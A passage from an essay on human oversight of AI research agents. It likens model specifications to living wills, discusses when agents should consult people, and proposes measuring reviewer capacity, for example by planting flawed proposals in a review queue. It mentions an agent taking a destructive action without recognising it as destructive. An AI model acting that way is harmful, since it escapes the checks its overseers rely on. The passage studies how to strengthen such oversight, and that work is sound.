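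Both texts tell models to consult people mainly when an action is risky or hard to reverse, or when instructions are unclear. Those are good reasons to ask, but they differ from Wennberg's. The choice between recipes A and B is easy to reverse and may fall well within an agent's instructions, so an agent could follow either text and still make that choice itself, even though reasonable people would disagree about it.

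These documents avoid some of the faults of living wills. A living will may not reach the hospital, whereas a developer can train a model on the text or include it with every task. The company can also revise its specification and answer questions about what it meant, which an unconscious patient can't do for her living will. This helps only if the people who wrote the specification notice that their views have changed, and Fagerlin and Schneider cite evidence that people often don't.

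The trade-off between general and specific instructions is harder to avoid. A statement that Claude should weigh helpfulness against harm doesn't determine how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent one harmful answer. A rule that set the number at 50 might be absurd for questions about poisons. Worked examples can help, but research agents will keep encountering cases that resemble none of them.

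Teno and colleagues found that doctors who fully intended to respect a directive didn't do so, because they never judged that it was time to apply it. Specifications may also fail in this way. An instruction to ask before a destructive action is useless if the agent doesn't recognise its action as destructive. A longer specification wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the failure comes from how the agent classifies its action.

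A company could also adopt a version of the durable power of attorney by naming a person with authority over each kind of choice, such as refusals, privacy or tests of the next model. Agents would ask that person whenever the written guidance didn't settle a choice. This would use some of the human time that the guidance saves, but only for choices that nobody had settled in advance.

### Measuring whether people can keep up

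The simplest measurements are the number of choices agents refer per thousand hours of work, the minutes a person spends on each, and how long each waits for an answer. Multiplying the first two by the agents' total hours gives the human time needed, which the company can compare with the time its staff have. It should repeat the calculation every few months because the work is growing fast.

A company could test whether people are deciding well, which those figures don't show, by adding proposals with a known serious flaw to the queue and comparing the share that reviewers reject in quiet and busy weeks. If the true rates were 90% and 70%, about 60 planted proposals in each kind of week would have a good chance of detecting the drop. Reviewers who reject fewer bad proposals when they are busy have too much to do, even if the queue doesn't grow.

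Two further tests would show how much a company can safely settle in advance. It could ask managers to make the same trade-offs again after six months, without reminding them of their earlier answers. If nearly a third of the answers changed, as patients' did, the company would need to renew its written guidance often. It could also repeat the living-will trial with models, giving only some of them the guidance and asking all of them to predict the managers' decisions on new cases. If the guidance didn't improve the predictions, the models would not be learning from it what the managers want.

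Outsiders would need to see the results, and that may be difficult. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Figures on how many choices agents referred, and how long people spent on each, would probably help competitors very little.
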